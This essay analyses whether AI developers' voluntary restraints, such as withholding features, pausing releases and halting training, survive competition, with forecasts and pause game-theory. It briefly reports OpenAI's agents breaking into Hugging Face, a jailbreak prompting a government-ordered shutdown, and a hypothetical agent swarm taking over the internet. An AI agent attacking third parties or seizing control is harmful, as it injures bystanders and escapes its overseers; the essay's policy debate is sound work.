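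Loosening a restriction is also not always a failure. Anthropic ended its 63-day restriction on Mythos-class models by building filters, and the public still cannot use the full hacking ability. This is the clearest example of an expensive restraint ending quickly, as the pessimists would predict, but the number of days doesn't show whether a developer built a working safeguard or gave in to competition. A better test is whether the dangerous use stays blocked afterwards. Fable 5 does fairly well on that test, while OpenAI's image generator does badly because NewsGuard could still make it produce false pictures of politicians.

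Investors don't always punish costly restraint, either. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the training delay, as Nolan reported, perhaps partly because the delay was short. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that the delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sells. Manton noted, more cynically, that a company with billions of dollars coming in would keep earning during a pause.

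That income would eventually fall. A company that withholds one feature loses roughly the sales that feature would have brought, while one that stops training loses little at first, then more each month as rivals release better models. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it most needs to pause, in which case the same delay would put it behind. The pessimists therefore have a stronger case about long halts than about short ones.

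### Why they might last

The optimistic argument is shorter:

1. Restraint lasted where people could see the harm and knew which company to blame.
2. A catastrophic capability would have both features, because the harm would be enormous and only a few companies could have caused it.
3. Restraint on catastrophic capabilities will therefore last.

Amodei is the best-known defender of something like this view, although his argument relies more on reputation than on victims. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for now he considers a halt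 "infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence, because the victim was known and nobody doubted whose agents had done it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. So visible harm can make a developer pause training, at least for a while, though by 1 September OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra.

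But among the product restraints, whether there were known victims did not predict how long the restraint lasted. A more serious problem is that a grave danger may not be visible beforehand. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked someone. An engineered disease, or a swarm of agents that took over the internet, might come without a smaller accident first to frighten everyone into stopping.

Blame may be unclear too. Companies with similar models could each use the marginal-risk argument to deny responsibility. If the attacker used an altered open-weight model, the company that published it may blame whoever removed the safeguards. In the cases where blame was clearest, such as the Grok pictures, the company's name was on the product and the victims could see what the product had made.

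Before a catastrophe, companies have to rely on test results and forecasts. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on that basis, before anyone had identified a victim. It is less clear that a company could sustain a halt for years because of a forecast, while rivals gained customers and nothing went wrong.

### Withholding a feature and halting development

Product restraints are also a poor guide to stronger restrictions because a company can withhold one feature and still sell the rest, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that halts training has no new model to sell, even with features removed.

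| | Withholding a feature | Pausing a release | Halting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the company sell? | The new model without the feature | Older models | Older models |
| Can its staff use the new ability? | Yes | Yes | No, it does not exist |
| Can trusted outsiders use it? | Yes, if the company approves them | Yes, if the company approves them | No |
| How would outsiders notice a breach? | By testing the product | By seeing a launch | Through inspectors or leaks |

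A company can still compromise on how much work it stops. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes that a company decide for itself what a pause covers. It might stop only its largest training runs, or it might also stop small experiments on new capabilities, and it would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. That would make a halt cheaper and less disruptive.

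However, exceptions weaken a halt more than they weaken a product limit. OpenAI's decision to let a hospital clone a patient's voice did not help fraudsters elsewhere. But if a company stops a large training run and lets other research continue, that research helps build the postponed model, which is why Lifland's group expected so little from Anthropic's six-week delay.

It is also harder to know when to end a halt, because a company cannot test a model it has not trained the way it can test a filter on an existing model. Outside evaluators can probably check whether Anthropic has made its weights more secure, but whether its alignment is good enough is much more contested. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On that view, restarting in January would be premature even if Anthropic met its own conditions.

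In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. That is reassuring for people who worry that a halt might never end, but it also suggests that a halt would need constant effort to maintain.

### Rivals who keep going

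When one company withholds a capability, others can still release it. Fraudsters could therefore get voice cloning from another seller, and if the capability were catastrophic, a rival's model could endanger everyone, including the company that held back. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in June, when it discussed a possible pause. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic's report concluded that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less than several in different countries pausing together, with checks on compliance.

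A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used hypothetical numbers to argue against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it stays in the race and 60% if it leaves. Stopping alone then looks worse than staying, but this comparison leaves out the chance that rivals would follow. If a joint pause raised the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and rivals joined with probability *p*, stopping permanently would give a chance of 0.60 + 0.35*p*. That exceeds 0.80 only if *p* is above about 57%.

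Irving's version is a conditional pause, in which the company resumes training if others do not follow. If a failed attempt reduces the company's lead and lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 75%, the chance with an attempt is 0.75 + 0.20*p*, so *p* has to exceed only 25% for the attempt to improve on 80%. These inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why a promise to resume matters and why the result depends so heavily on whether rivals would join. Irving also warns that a conditional pause would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do.

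The record is mixed on how often rivals join. Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM within three days in June 2020, and Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2, but Clearview, Stability AI and the students at Brown University went ahead. Big companies with reputations to protect sometimes copied each other, while newcomers often saw an opportunity. Students cannot afford to train today's most advanced models, so a halt would have fewer potential holdouts than GPT-2 did, though each one would matter far more.

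Restraint can still slow a rival that depends on copying. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reply to the claim that a slowdown only gives rivals the lead, but it doesn't apply to a rival that has already caught up.

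*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should be told and should also pause related work. They would restart only after meeting safety thresholds. This would reduce the disadvantage of finding a problem first, provided that every capable developer took part.

The writer Scott Alexander would also like everyone, including governments, to pause together. His second choice, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he opposes telling companies to stop regardless of what others do, and wants to preserve a fallback in which careful companies build a lead and use it to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this approach amounts to much the same as an openly nationalist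 race, since each side thinks it is the good one. Mowshowitz expects in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that reasonable calls to stop will help even if the world ends up relying on the fallback.

Under the fallback, the careful companies would release their model at the last moment before less careful ones caught up. The first Claude is a small precedent, since Anthropic held it back until rivals had narrowed its lead. This kind of restraint is designed to end as competitors catch up. If CA23's estimate of Anthropic's lead is correct, Anthropic's restraint would last less than a month.

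### What the Fable 5 shutdown adds

After the government's order of June 2026, customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, even though Anthropic had just launched the model and wanted to keep selling it. No company withdrew its leading model from paying customers in any of the voluntary cases. A government can force a company to take losses it would not choose, and could in principle do the same to every domestic rival at once.

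But this restriction was shorter than any voluntary restraint that a company has lifted. As in earlier cases, it ended after the developer, Anthropic, strengthened its safeguards. TechSpot reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing unit, had evaluated both the original and the updated safeguards.

This one case, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called unprecedented, is almost no evidence of whether a government would hold several companies back for a year over a danger that nobody knew how to fix. The order targeted foreign nationals, so Americans lost access only as a side effect. The dispute concerned a jailbreak that Anthropic could fix within weeks, and rivals' models stayed on sale.

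### Forecasts that could prove wrong

The product cases and the differences between a feature and a halt support five forecasts. None is close to certain.

- **Anthropic's release pause will not long outlast a rival's better product.** If a rival offers the public a model that independent testers rank clearly above Fable 5.2, Anthropic will probably resume general releases within 90 days. A longer pause would count against the pessimists. If Anthropic resumes before any such launch and publishes evidence of better filters, safeguards will be the likelier explanation.
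- **Anthropic will start its delayed training run by 28 February 2027.** Amodei has said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as CyberScoop reported. An extension of three months or more, while rivals kept training, would be the best evidence yet that a company can sustain a costly halt alone.
- **Rivals will copy the cheap measure and avoid the expensive one.** By 30 June 2027, at least one other leading developer will probably adopt a waiting period of 14 days or more before using new models for capabilities research. None will delay a major training run by six weeks unless an incident forces it to. A voluntary delay of that length would support Amodei's view that good examples spread.
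- **Anthropic will not adopt a 60-day wait alone by the end of 2027.** Häggström criticises Amodei for supporting longer waits but not adopting them without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The forecast fails if Anthropic adopts one with no law or agreement binding its rivals.
- **The full hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models will still require approval on 7 April 2027.** That will be a year after the first announcement. Anthropic can sell the rest of each model, and no filter reliably separates defenders from attackers, so this limit should survive even if an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview. If Anthropic opened the ability to everyone soon after such a model appeared, competition would have ended a restraint that had most of the advantages a training halt lacks.
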